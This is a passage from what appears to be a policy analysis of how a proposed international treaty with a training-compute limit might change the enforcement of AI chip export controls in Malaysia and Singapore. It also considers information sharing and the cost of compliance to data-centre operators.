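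On balance, the cases support the second reading for shipments and leave the question open for computing. They also show that the supplier country has much of the information and does not always share it, a problem neither reading covers.

### Would an agreement they had joined change this?

A risk agreement would give governments part of the reason they now lack to enforce chip controls. Singapore's government has taken a position similar to India's. It said in 2025 that it enforces export controls agreed among many countries but is not legally obliged to enforce one country's own. Such a policy is easy to announce, and both governments might be reluctant to stop a profitable trade. Still, under an agreement they could no longer argue that the rules are another country's. Malaysia's permit rule is modest evidence that this can work, because the government based it on a law that already implemented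 an international obligation.

The content of the rules would matter as much as their origin. The American controls sort customers by nationality, so Malaysia can comply fully only by losing business from its biggest foreign market. A training limit like the one in the draft treaty would apply equally to Chinese, American and Malaysian customers. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Johor to answer its users' questions, and would need approval only for large training runs. Anwar's government should find this much easier to accept if China had joined the treaty. Otherwise, Malaysia would face much the same choice as it does now.

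An agreement could also supply the missing information if the technical body collected chip makers' sales records and gave each country the entries for its own territory. Under the draft, members report to a register kept by the body, but a member that starts with no list of its own, as Malaysia did, would first need data from the body.

Under a treaty, as under limits set by Washington, an operator that lost a training customer would still lose the income, and the host government would lose some of the investment. Malaysia complied quickly in November 2026 because lenders were already withdrawing. A treaty without a similar penalty would have to rely on the permit office's sense of duty or include compensation for the lost business.
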